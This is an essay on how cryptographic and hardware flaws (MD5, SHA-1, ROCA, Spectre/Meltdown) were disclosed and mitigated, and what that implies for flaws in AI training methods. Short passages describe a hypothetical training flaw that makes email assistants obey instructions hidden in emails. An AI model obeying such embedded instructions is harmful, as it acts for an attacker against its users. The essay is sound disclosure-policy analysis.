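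Digital signatures rely on hashes because the signer signs a document's hash rather than the document itself. A secure website, for example, presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certification authority (CA) checks who controls the name and then signs the certificate's hash. Browsers come with a list of trusted CAs.

Suppose an attacker who owns attacker.example prepares two certificates, one for that name and one for bank.example, and adjusts filler in each until both have the hash 7f3a. The certificate authority confirms that the attacker owns attacker.example and signs 7f3a. The attacker then copies the signature onto the bank.example certificate. A browser that receives this certificate computes 7f3a, finds that the signature matches, and shows a closed padlock. The attacker has to craft both certificates in advance, so the attack does not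 work on a certificate that the bank already holds.

### MD5: from the first collisions to a rogue authority

Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and other researchers began pointing out weaknesses in 1993. In *MD5 collisions?*, sent to a cryptography mailing list on 16 August 2004, Rescorla (2004) drew attention to a paper already on a public server that gave collisions for MD5 and three other hash functions. The first MD5 collision had taken about an hour to compute, and further ones with the same opening took between 15 seconds and five minutes. Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu published the full method in 2005.

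These collisions were difficult to exploit. The two inputs could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking data, so two colliding certificates had to carry the same name. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed this limit with a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different openings, P and P′, and computes blocks C and C′ such that

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

where ‖ joins the pieces and S is any shared ending. MD5 works through its input block by block and updates an internal state as it goes. Once both inputs have reached the same state, identical blocks keep them there, which is why the ending can be anything. P can now contain the attacker's own name and P′ somebody else's.

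In *MD5 considered harmful today* (2008), Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues tried this on a real CA. They first collected more than 100,000 website certificates in a week, of which about 30,000 came from CAs that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 of those were signed with MD5, and the RapidSSL brand had issued 97% of the 9,000. Six CAs had signed certificates with MD5 during 2008.

Before computing the collision, the attacker needs to know the whole opening of the certificate, including the serial number and dates that the CA fills in. RapidSSL issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer's final click and numbered them in sequence. The team guessed what number the counter would reach by Sunday night, computed a collision on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and then bought certificates to push the counter up to the right value. They failed on the first three weekends because of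 bad timing or other customers' orders, and succeeded on the fourth. The certificates cost $657 in total.

The forged certificate made its holder a CA, so the team could sign certificates for any website and common browsers would accept them. This exposed even sites whose own certificates used a sound hash function. To limit the danger, the team dated the forged certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would reject it as expired, and kept its private key secret.

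### Who heard first, and what stayed secret

The team presented the attack in Berlin on 30 December 2008. It had already briefed Microsoft and Mozilla under a non-disclosure agreement negotiated by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In a mailing-list post the day after the presentation, Sotirov (2008) credited Microsoft with helping to notify the affected certificate authorities and acting as the go-between.

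The agreement was partly meant to protect the researchers, who feared, according to Bellovin's *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* (2008), that someone would use legal pressure to stop the talk if word got out. Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, complained that it seemed to be the only party nobody had briefed. One of the researchers said that Microsoft had told Verisign to stop using MD5. Both statements could be true if Verisign received that advice without hearing about the attack.

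Verisign was also the company that could end the attack fastest. The successful certificate dates from 3 November, so RapidSSL kept signing with MD5 for eight weeks after the team had shown that the attack worked. Verisign had planned to finish phasing out MD5 at the end of January, but after the talk the change took about a day, and new RapidSSL certificates used SHA-1 by 31 December, according to NIST's *CVE-2004-2761 Detail*. Bellovin thought a year to plan such a change and another to carry it out would have been reasonable, but more than four years had passed since the first collisions, and every browser already supported SHA-1.

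The researchers withheld their code and the improvements that had made their collision search fast enough. They estimated that a skilled team with experience in the area would need at least a month to repeat the work. CAs that could not drop MD5 at once could use that time to randomise their serial numbers, which makes the start of a certificate unpredictable. The researchers published the method on 11 March 2009, 71 days after the talk, in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* (Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, 2009), and released the code in June. RapidSSL did not need this time, but the delay may have helped CAs outside the survey, such as those that sign software or email.

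### CVE-2004-2761: one ID, several readings

In early January 2009 US-CERT, a US government response team, published a notice with the instruction "Do not use the MD5 algorithm". CVE-2004-2761 appeared in the National Vulnerability Database on 5 January, six days after the talk. The 2004 in its name refers to the year of the collisions, more than four years earlier. The entry lists four mitigating factors, one of which is that the researchers had not released the specifics.

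The ID gave the flaw a common name, but each database's maintainers had to work out which products it applied to, and their answers differ. MITRE's official record gives both vendor and product as "n/a", which would not satisfy the current rule that every record must identify an affected product. INCIBE's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists MD5 and the X.509 certificate format as the vulnerable products and names the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, as their vendor. Ubuntu's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) lists fixed versions of Firefox and of NSS, a security library. INCIBE scores the flaw 5.0 and Ubuntu scores it 9.8, though they use different versions of CVSS.

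### Flame and the system Microsoft overlooked

In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, spyware found mostly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Trail of Bits' *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) called this the first MD5 collision attack discovered in real use.

Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) traced the certificate to a licensing service for Terminal Server, a Windows product for remote access. The service still signed with MD5, and its serial numbers were predictable. The forged certificate was valid from 19 February 2010, 13 months after Microsoft had barred other CAs from using MD5 signatures. Microsoft had been one of the first to hear of the 2008 attack and had passed the warning on, yet this early notice did not protect the licensing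 service. Stevens writes in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that the company put great effort into moving to better hash functions but overlooked its own licensing service.

Keeping the attack code secret beyond June 2009, when it was published, would probably not have stopped Flame. Microsoft pointed to the published algorithm, and Stevens at first assumed that Flame had used it. But his analysis for CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, found a different and previously unknown variant, which may have been in development before the code came out. The release still carried a risk, because any knowledgeable attacker could have used the code against the licensing service for almost three years. The researchers had published it believing that CAs no longer used MD5.

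Microsoft responded by invalidating every past and present CA connected with the service. The replacement certificates used SHA-1, which researchers had broken in theory seven years earlier.

### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to a collision

NIST, the US standards institute, was responsible for SHA-1, which it had published as a standard in 1995. In 2005 Wang's team described an attack that would take about 2^69 steps (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020, *SHA-1 is a Shambles*), some 2,000 times less work than trial and error but still more than anyone could run. NIST advised users to replace SHA-1 by 2010, deprecated it in 2011 and barred it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. In August 2015 NIST was still telling federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, according to SecurityWeek.

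The first public SHA-1 collision was announced on 23 February 2017. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) reported that finding it took about 2^63 SHA-1 computations. The first phase took the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor, and the second took the equivalent of 110 years on a single graphics processor. Renting machines for the second phase would have cost roughly $560,000, according to an estimate in Security Affairs' *SHAttered attack, Google and CWI conducted the first SHA-1 collision attack*.

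The team published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, along with a detailed account of its techniques. Citing Google's disclosure policy, it waited 90 days before releasing code that would let anyone make such a pair from two images. The 90 days began with the public announcement, rather than with a private report to a supplier as in ordinary disclosure, and gave users time to protect themselves.

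It is debatable how much protection the delay in releasing the code provided. Like MD5, SHA-1 processes data block by block, so a forger could in principle take the colliding openings of the two published PDFs and add new content after them without repeating the large computation. The code mainly saved forgers from having to work out how to do this.

The free detection tool that came with the announcement may have been more useful. Stevens had described the principle in *Counter-cryptanalysis* before anyone produced a SHA-1 collision. Known attacks leave traces that a program can find with only one of the two colliding files. He estimated that checking for them takes about 15 times as long as computing the hash alone. Google added a similar check to Gmail. SHA-1 was still as weak, but software that still had to accept it could reject forgeries made by known methods.

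CWI and Google (2017) wrote in their press release that "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". This seems a little harsh for web certificates, since CAs had mostly stopped issuing SHA-1 ones seven weeks earlier, but it was fair for much other software. Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin reported that people could still buy a SHA-1 certificate from a trusted CA and that many email programs accepted such certificates.

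Leurent and Peyrin carried out the first chosen-prefix collision on SHA-1. They ran 900 rented graphics processors for two months and paid $75,000, but estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision only $11,000. They used the collision to forge an identity in PGP, an encryption system whose users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. They had discussed the attack with the developers of GnuPG, a widely used PGP program, in May 2019, and told them of the collision on 1 October. GnuPG released a countermeasure on 25 November. OpenSSL and CAcert, which signs PGP keys, learned of it in mid-December, only weeks before publication. The two researchers lacked the resources to notify everyone affected, and they held back their code for a time.

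NIST (2022) has since set a deadline of 31 December 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack. After that date, it will move any validated cryptographic product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. Until then, SHA-1 remains approved for some purposes that do not depend on collision resistance (reply to Goldman, 2026, in *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*).

### The norm and the years of migration

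Cryptographers usually publish a weakness as soon as they have established it, before anyone can exploit it. If they later build a working attack, they may warn the most exposed suppliers and withhold the code, and sometimes part of the method, for a few months. Any standards body responsible sets a date for moving to a replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI departed from this norm in their joint statement of 5 December 2026. They disclosed that each had found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but they named no algorithms and gave no methods.

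The argument for early publication is that it reaches users whom the finder could never list and lets other researchers improve the attack, which gives everyone a better idea of how much time is left. But publication alone persuaded few organisations to migrate. Stevens blames cost, laxness and the lack of convincing examples of abuse. For SHA-1, Leurent and Peyrin add that a real collision took more than a decade to appear and that plain collisions are hard to use against a working system. RapidSSL kept using MD5 despite four years of papers, and stopped within a day of a demonstration. In the slides for their 2008 talk, Sotirov and colleagues concluded that making a theoretical attack real is sometimes the only way to bring about change.

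Researchers withheld attack details for months, a short time compared with the years that migration took. Withholding the details helped organisations that were ready to act once they had seen an attack work, but did little for those that did not know they were affected, as happened with Microsoft's licensing service.

### What carries over to training methods

Publishing the theory and withholding the attack works only if the step from one to the other is difficult. For SHA-1, that step took twelve years and an enormous computation. With the invented email recipe from the previous section, anyone who learns that the assistants obey orders inside emails can immediately write an email that exploits the flaw. A finder could publish early if exploiting a flaw required, say, planting large amounts of training data, but would have more reason to warn developers privately first if a one-sentence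 description were enough to exploit it.

Training methods also lack an equivalent of NIST. The MD5 case suggests that organisations other than a standards body can force a change, because Microsoft and the other browser makers decided which CAs their users would trust. Nobody keeps a comparable list of acceptable training recipes. Maintainers of training libraries could remove a flawed method or change a default, and large customers could refuse models trained with it, but both would depend on developers disclosing what they used. Model weights don't include a label for the training method, whereas every certificate includes the name of the hash function its signer used, which is why Sotirov and colleagues could find the affected CAs in a week.

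CERT/CC's instruction not to use MD5 was practical because SHA-1 was already in every browser and the stronger SHA-2 family had existed since 2001. It could not tell developers to stop using gradient descent, because they have no ready replacement. An available replacement can also be a poor one. The 2008 team warned that SHA-1 would probably fail in the same way as MD5, but CAs moved to it anyway because it was the easiest change. Developers in a hurry could likewise switch to a close variant of a flawed training method and keep the flaw.

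Existing signatures posed a problem similar to that of models already trained. Legitimately issued MD5 certificates were safe, but a forger could backdate a new one, so browsers could not rely on an old date as proof that a certificate was genuine. Sotirov and colleagues left open whether CAs should revoke all MD5 certificates, given the expense. GnuPG rejected SHA-1 identity signatures dated after 19 January 2019 and accepted older ones. Developers could adopt a similar rule for training by banning a flawed method from new runs after a set date while leaving existing models in service. Unlike legitimate older signatures, which were sound, those models would still have the flaw.

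## ROCA: a key-generation flaw that stayed in the keys

ROCA (CVE-2017-15361), short for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", is a flaw that researchers found in 2017 in a software library from Infineon, a German chip maker. The library had been generating weak cryptographic keys since at least 2012. Unlike the old SHA-1 signatures, which were sound, every key the faulty procedure made was weak. Infineon could correct the library, but each existing key stayed weak until its owner replaced it.

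### A shortcut for finding primes

The keys were for RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures. To make an RSA key, a device picks two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. Other people use N to encrypt messages to the key's owner or to check the owner's signatures. Anyone who can factor N, recovering p and q, can read those messages and forge the owner's signatures. If p and q are properly random, no publicly known method can factor a 2048-bit N in practice.

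Finding large primes is slow on a smartcard's small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut called Fast Prime. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the method's foundations to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later. Germany's federal information security office certified the key-generation function without finding any mathematical weakness. Outsiders could not check the function because Infineon kept the source code secret.

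Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the shortcut from keys that they had exported from Infineon's cards. Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for all keys of a given length. Only k and a vary. A number built this way is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, which saves the chip from testing many hopeless candidates. But M is nearly as large as p, so k and a have little room to vary. In a 512-bit key each prime has 256 bits, yet the library could produce only about 2^99 different ones.

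The pattern also shows in the public number N. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and powers of 65537 leave only 10 or 1. Both primes therefore leave 1 or 10, and so does their product. An ordinary N can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When divided by 37, an Infineon N leaves 1, 10 or 26, while an ordinary N can leave any of 36 remainders. About one ordinary key in 60 would pass both checks by chance, but almost none would pass the full test, which checks every prime in M. The full test takes microseconds. It recognised all of 3 million keys from the library and wrongly flagged none of a million keys from OpenSSL.

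### The cost of breaking a key

Recognising a weak key is much easier than factoring it. The attack relies on a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith, which recovers a whole prime once the attacker knows about half of its bits. An attacker who guesses a correctly knows the remainder of p after division by M, which is more than enough. For a 2048-bit key, however, there are about 2^255 values of a to try. Nemec and colleagues replaced M with one of its divisors, chosen to be just large enough for Coppersmith's method to work. This cut the number of guesses to about 2^34, each taking a fifth of a second. Their worst-case estimates for common key lengths were:

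| Key length | Guesses | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 4096 bits | 2^55 | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

On average an attacker would need half as much. The work also divides easily, so a thousand cores could break any 2048-bit key within about seven weeks. The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048-bit keys, it ran the attack only on ones it knew it could break quickly, and extrapolated from the results.

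### Eight months of embargo

The team came mainly from CRoCS, a security research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. According to the timeline in CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the team found the flaw at the end of January 2017, reported it to Infineon on 1 February and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Infineon confirmed the flaw and took responsibility for notifying other affected parties.

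Some suppliers fixed their products before the flaw was announced. Yubico, which makes security tokens, used a different key generator in every YubiKey 4 it shipped after 6 June, according to its *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017). Patches for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many laptops, followed on 10 October, according to Reuters' *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (2017). On 16 October the researchers announced the flaw and released a free tool for checking keys. They withheld the full paper until 30 October and did not release their factoring code with it.

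The two weeks between the announcement and the paper gave little protection, because the tool that users needed to find their weak keys also revealed the keys' structure. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) describes how two cryptographers read the tool's source code, which listed the remainders that an Infineon key could leave. They had the main ideas of the attack within a day and working software within a week, without working on it full time. A later version ran 5 to 25% faster than the original. The researchers who had found the flaw did confirm one of their early guesses, but a capable attacker might not have needed that help.

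Bernstein (2017) criticized the longer embargo, blaming Infineon for delaying public awareness for nine months. Bernstein and Lange had no direct evidence of attacks, but their best guess was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier, partly because an August 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. If so, the embargo mostly kept users from protecting themselves. But if attackers didn't yet know about the flaw, an announcement in February would have pointed them to millions of weak keys before most owners could replace them.

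### How Estonia found out

Estonia had more at stake than most users. Its citizens use their identity cards to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services and to sign legal documents. Gemalto made the cards with Infineon's chips, so a warning from Infineon had to pass through at least one other company to reach the government.

Estonia received no usable warning until 30 August, when the researchers themselves told its Information System Authority (RIA), 210 days after the report to Infineon and 61 days before the paper came out. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) drew on interviews with 41 experts involved in the response, who credited personal contacts for the warning. By their account, Infineon issued an official notification in May, but in June its representative in Estonia denied that a fault recently reported by Austria had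 anything to do with Estonia's chips. Austria's notice to other EU countries was too general for Estonian experts to see that it applied to them. The interviewees suspected that Infineon either considered Estonia a minor client or wanted to keep the flaw quiet until it had a patch.

ERR News' *Ratas* reported that a Gemalto representative claimed to have warned the Estonian authorities on 15 June, and that the prime minister denied this. Estonia later brought claims against the company for withholding information. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) partly blames the official channels, which were designed for incidents that had already done damage. No one had yet broken into an Estonian card, so the channels were not suited to the flaw.

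Estonia went public on 5 September, almost six weeks before the researchers did. In *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), RIA told citizens that the problem affected almost 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, but it gave no technical details and did not name Infineon. RIA also restricted access to the public database of cardholders' keys, which helped because an attacker cannot start factoring without the public modulus N. Nemec and colleagues had earlier used the same database to sample the keys of 130,152 citizens, and found that 55% of those keys were weak.

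### New keys on old cards

Estonia could not repair the library on cards it had already issued, because the code was in read-only memory. But the chips also contained code for elliptic curve cryptography, another way of making keys and signatures, which did not have the flaw. The government decided to keep the cards and give each one new elliptic curve keys. It chose a method already on the chip partly because a new one would have needed lengthy European certification. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, settling on the idea was quick, and most of the time went into writing and testing the card software and preparing the online services to accept the new keys.

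The update came out on 25 October, and large-scale renewal began on 31 October, a day after the paper appeared. RIA admits in *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) that there were technical problems from the start. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said there had been no time to test the renewal process and that earlier notice would have made it smoother. On 2 November the government decided that, from midnight the next day, it would block the certificates of all cards that still had weak keys. In a statement published by ID.ee (2017), it explained that international cybercrime networks had become aware of the flaw. For the first weekend, renewal was open only to about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors.

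The block covered 760,000 cards, which still worked as ordinary identity documents. By the end of March 2018 holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authorities then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year. RIA knew of no case of abuse of the flaw. Most renewals were remote, with 339,000 cards renewed from people's own computers by 28 March and 132,000 at police service points, according to RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018).

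### Repairing the generator and repairing its output

Yubico's change in June protected people who bought a token afterwards, but a token sold in May still had the old generator and any weak keys it had made. The token's owner had to learn of the flaw, test the key, make a new one (on another device if necessary) and give it to everyone who used the old one. Neither Infineon nor Yubico could do all of this for the owner. When Nemec and colleagues checked 4.7 million login keys belonging to software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, they found 447 from the faulty library, more than half of which were short enough to break.

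Owners could not replace some keys, such as the one that a TPM's manufacturer installs permanently so that other systems can recognise the chip as genuine. Replacing a weak key also did not protect its past uses. Someone who had recorded encrypted emails could still factor the old key years later and read them. Estonia's legal signatures were better protected because they had always carried time stamps. As Cybernetica points out, these could prove that someone had signed a document before the flaw became known.

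A flawed training method divides the work in the same way. Even if the invented email recipe were corrected, companies A and B would still have to retrain or withdraw their assistants, and their customers would have to install the replacements. A student model distilled from A's assistant might need to be replaced separately.

### Where models differ from keys

The first difference between ROCA and a flaw in an AI training method is how easily each can be detected. Every key from Infineon's library had the same mathematical pattern, and anyone with the public key could check for it without access to the device. Models seldom have such a definite sign. If a tester sends an email assistant a thousand messages with hidden instructions and it follows one, the flaw is present, but an assistant that follows none of them may still follow the next. Some training flaws might leave a recognisable trace,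 such as the same odd response to a known phrase, but a finder cannot count on one.

Keys are also much easier to replace than models. A new key does the same job as the old one, and most Estonians could get theirs at home on a card they already had. Retraining a model is slow, and the new model may behave differently, so its users have to test it again. Estonia could also disable the weak keys centrally by suspending the certificates that online services relied on. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it just as quickly, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

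Estonia's fallback was a second cryptographic method on the same chip, and RIA thought the damage would have been much worse without it. A business could similarly keep a second model ready, but it would first need to confirm that the two developers had not used the same flawed method.

Infineon owned the flawed key generator and had a list of its direct customers, but its warning still failed to reach a government that depended on the chips. Someone who finds a flaw in a training method that no one owns would have even more reason to contact the most exposed users directly, as the researchers did with Estonia.

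The ROCA researchers could safely give RIA, and later everyone, a way to check keys, because breaking a 2048-bit key still took a separate attack and up to $40,000 of computing. A test message for the email recipe would itself be an attack, so the finder could not publish a test for customers without also helping attackers.

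## Spectre and Meltdown: one design flaw shared by competitors

Spectre and Meltdown came from a design practice that rival chip makers had all adopted, whereas Infineon alone could correct the library behind ROCA. Each chip maker therefore had to protect its own products while sharing a secret with its competitors. Intel, AMD and Arm learned of the flaws in June 2017. Many cloud companies, software projects and government agencies that had to respond learned of them only when the public did, in January 2018. The argument over who should have had early notice reached the US Congress.

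### How a wrong guess leaks data

Processors work much faster than memory can supply data, and a single fetch can take several hundred cycles, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. To save time, a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. It also guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache.

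Suppose a program keeps a list of 16 items and checks, before reading one, that the requested position is 16 or lower. An attacker asks for position 5,000, which holds part of a password. If the list's length is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for it. While waiting, it predicts that the check will succeed, as it did for the attacker's last hundred requests, and reads that part of the password. If the program's next instruction loads one of two other locations depending on what was just read, the processor performs that load too. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards its work. The attacker then times a read of both locations, and the faster one reveals one bit of the password.

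The two original Spectre attacks trick a program into leaking its own memory. In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads memory that belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and leaks it through the cache before the processor blocks the read. Horn (2018), the Project Zero researcher who reported the flaws, used one Spectre attack to read an Intel machine's kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. The other Spectre attack worked from inside a virtual machine, the kind of shared computer that cloud companies rent out, and read the host's memory at about 1,500 bytes per second. Cloud companies had the most to lose because they run many customers' programs on the same hardware.

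Speculative execution was almost 30 years old by then and had been widespread for 15 to 20 years. Intel, AMD and Arm had each designed their own version, which made them peers under FIRST's multi-party guidelines. They shared no component that one of them could repair for the others. Paul Kocher, another of Spectre's discoverers, told the National Academies workshop that speculative execution works as designed and that the problem is the design. Intel similarly told Project Zero, in its own defence, that the flaws did not mean a processor was working outside its specification.

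Exposure still varied between chipmakers. Arm said that the vast majority of chips based on its processors were unaffected. AMD at first put its risk from one Spectre attack at "near zero". Days later, according to Fortune's *AMD Chips Vulnerable to Both Variants of Spectre Security Flaw* (2018), it announced that its processors were susceptible to both Spectre attacks, but insisted that its position had not changed. Horn's team had tested chips from all three companies, so it knew to contact all three.

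### Seven months under embargo

Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 and added Meltdown before the end of July. On 28 July another researcher, Anders Fogh, published an account of a failed attempt to read kernel memory in much the same way as Meltdown does. Horn credits ten other people with reporting the flaws before they became public. One group, at Graz University of Technology in Austria, finished a working attack on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately, but waited nine days for a reply, according to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*. Several teams found the flaws within months of one another, so a capable attacker might have found them too.

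Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have ended on 30 August. AMD told Congress that Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, for a total of 222 days, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. For ordinary software flaws, Linux kernel developers accept an embargo of seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to slides from Kernel Recipes (2019), a Linux conference.

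The embargo broke six days early. Protecting Linux against Meltdown required large changes to the kernel, which developers made in public. *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) quotes an observer who thought one change had "all the markings of a security patch" being rushed to meet a deadline. The Register, a British technology news site, reported on the flaws on 2 January. Google (2018) published the next day, explaining that press reports and speculation had raised the risk of exploitation.

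### Who heard early

Arm mostly licenses processor designs to other companies. Its chief marketing officer told a Senate hearing in July 2018 that Arm had informed customers at different times, depending on what they could do about the flaws (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*). Within ten days, Arm informed the customers who design their own Arm-compatible processors, because it could not tell whether those processors were vulnerable. Customers who manufacture Arm's finished designs did not need to develop their own mitigations, and Arm informed them in January 2018.

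Intel first worked on mitigations with a core group, then told selected computer makers and cloud providers under confidentiality agreements. It declined to name those companies. A Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business ran as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, named Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among the companies that had advance notice. A person familiar with Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, told the newspaper that Alibaba had advance notice too.

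Google's own incident responders were almost not told about the flaw. Project Zero treats Google like any other company, and it told the chip makers in its report that nobody else knew, including Google, and that they were responsible for telling whoever needed to know. The chip makers overlooked that passage and assumed Google knew. One of the responders, whose talk TechTarget (2018) covered, found out only in mid-July, 45 days after the report.

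Linux runs on most cloud servers, but by 25 October its kernel developers had heard only rumours. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, told eWeek that they heard even those only because another large operating-system supplier pressed Intel to tell them. The kernel's security team normally brings all the Linux distributors together, but Intel then briefed SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately, would not let the developers talk to each other, and never told Oracle, which has its own distribution.

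Smaller operating systems had less warning. FreeBSD received a confidential briefing in late December. On 8 January its security officer wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (Tetlow, 2018) that the late notice had delayed its fixes and that the Meltdown patch still needed about a week of testing. OpenBSD and DragonFly BSD apparently received no notice. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, called the process "selective disclosure" that favoured the largest companies (interview quoted in Slashdot, *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug*).

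The US government mostly learned of the flaws from the news. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft told the House Energy and Commerce Committee they had not notified CERT/CC or US-CERT before 3 January. The White House's top cybersecurity official wrote that the National Security Agency had not known either. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate hearing, said only IBM had contacted the government beforehand. FIRST had published a version of its multi-party guidelines in June 2017, the month of Horn's report, but no supplier asked CERT/CC to coordinate.

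### The companies' case for a small circle

Intel (2018) defended its choices in a letter to the House committee. It had told only companies that could help protect users, because telling anyone else would have made a leak more likely without producing mitigations any sooner. It had no indication that anyone was exploiting the flaws. It also judged the risk to most industrial control systems low, since an attacker has to run code on the target machine and those systems rarely allow new software. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but on 3 January it had still not told US-CERT.

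The other companies mostly deferred to someone else. Google let the chip makers decide whether to inform governments, and did not assess the risk from flaws in other companies' products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. AMD had accepted Google's deadlines. Arm pointed out that it could not repair chips that other companies made from its designs.

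Large cloud providers were a sensible choice for early notice because each could protect many customers at once. On 3 January, Amazon announced that all but a small single-digit percentage of its main cloud service's machines were already protected (Fortune, 2018). Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the Senate that the process was "reasonably successful", though he thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

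The way the secret came out slightly weakens Intel's argument. The visible clue was work on Linux that had to happen before publication, and leaving out CERT/CC or OpenBSD did not hide that work. Telling more organisations might still have caused an earlier leak. CERT/CC's experience suggests that this risk is tolerable, since Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. But few of those cases were probably as tempting to talk about, and Manion himself doubted that such a large case could stay secret for long.

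### The cost to those left out

Early notice gave some companies an advantage over their competitors. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could reassure cloud customers almost immediately, while smaller providers were only starting work. "Other folks had a six-month head start," the chief technology officer of Joyent, a smaller cloud provider, told the Wall Street Journal. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January, and Rackspace had several teams working on one later that month. Intel may not have intended to favour its largest customers, but a rule of telling whoever can protect the most users will usually favour them.

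DragonFly BSD's developers had fixes within about 48 hours of publication. Sherrill (2018), in *Intel vulnerability discussion*, concluded from this that their users could have been safe almost six months sooner. The speed could also support Intel's side, because a project that can write fixes in two days doesn't need six months' notice. DragonFly's code is also public, so a fix released in July would have exposed the flaw in everyone else's products. A briefing a week or two before publication would have addressed most of the complaint. Manion recommended something similar for suppliers that accept only short embargoes.

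Leaving out the official responders led to poor advice on the first day. US-CERT initially linked to guidance that only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws. This was largely correct technically, but users could not act on it because Intel had no redesigned processor to sell. US-CERT later told people to install patches. Manion added that the surprise had distracted many organisations from security problems that may have been more urgent.

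China's government may have learned of the flaws before the U.S. government did, which would have been politically awkward. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, considered it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because it routinely monitors such communications. Lenovo replied that a non-disclosure agreement covered the information, and Alibaba called any suggestion that it had told the government "speculative and baseless". Researchers had no evidence of misuse, and China did not yet require suppliers to report flaws to the state. Excluding foreign companies would have left their customers unprotected and, according to Defense One (2018), Manion told the hearing that excluding them would be difficult in practice.

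Governments also differ from other recipients because they may want to exploit a flaw as well as defend against it. Manion suggested informing governments that suppliers trust to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. Microsoft already ran a programme that gave qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures, but the news here came out six days early, so that notice would have come too late. CERT/CC did not offer to coordinate every such case. Manion thought no single global coordinator could, and proposed a more formal network of national or independent ones.

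Arm had changed its practice by the time of the Senate hearing. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm told the affected manufacturers about a month before publication and sent its chief architect to brief the Department of Homeland Security.

### Patches first, new processors later

Chip makers could not repair processors already in use, so they and their software partners released mitigations in operating systems and in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update. The mitigations slowed computers down. Manion expected that individual users might not notice, but that operators of busy servers might have to buy more machines.

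Some of the early mitigations were also faulty, despite the long embargo. Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers in advance so they could avoid compatibility problems, yet some antivirus software still stopped working. Kocher blamed the instability partly on a lack of time for testing. Many of the people who might have tested the patches had not been told about the flaws during the embargo.

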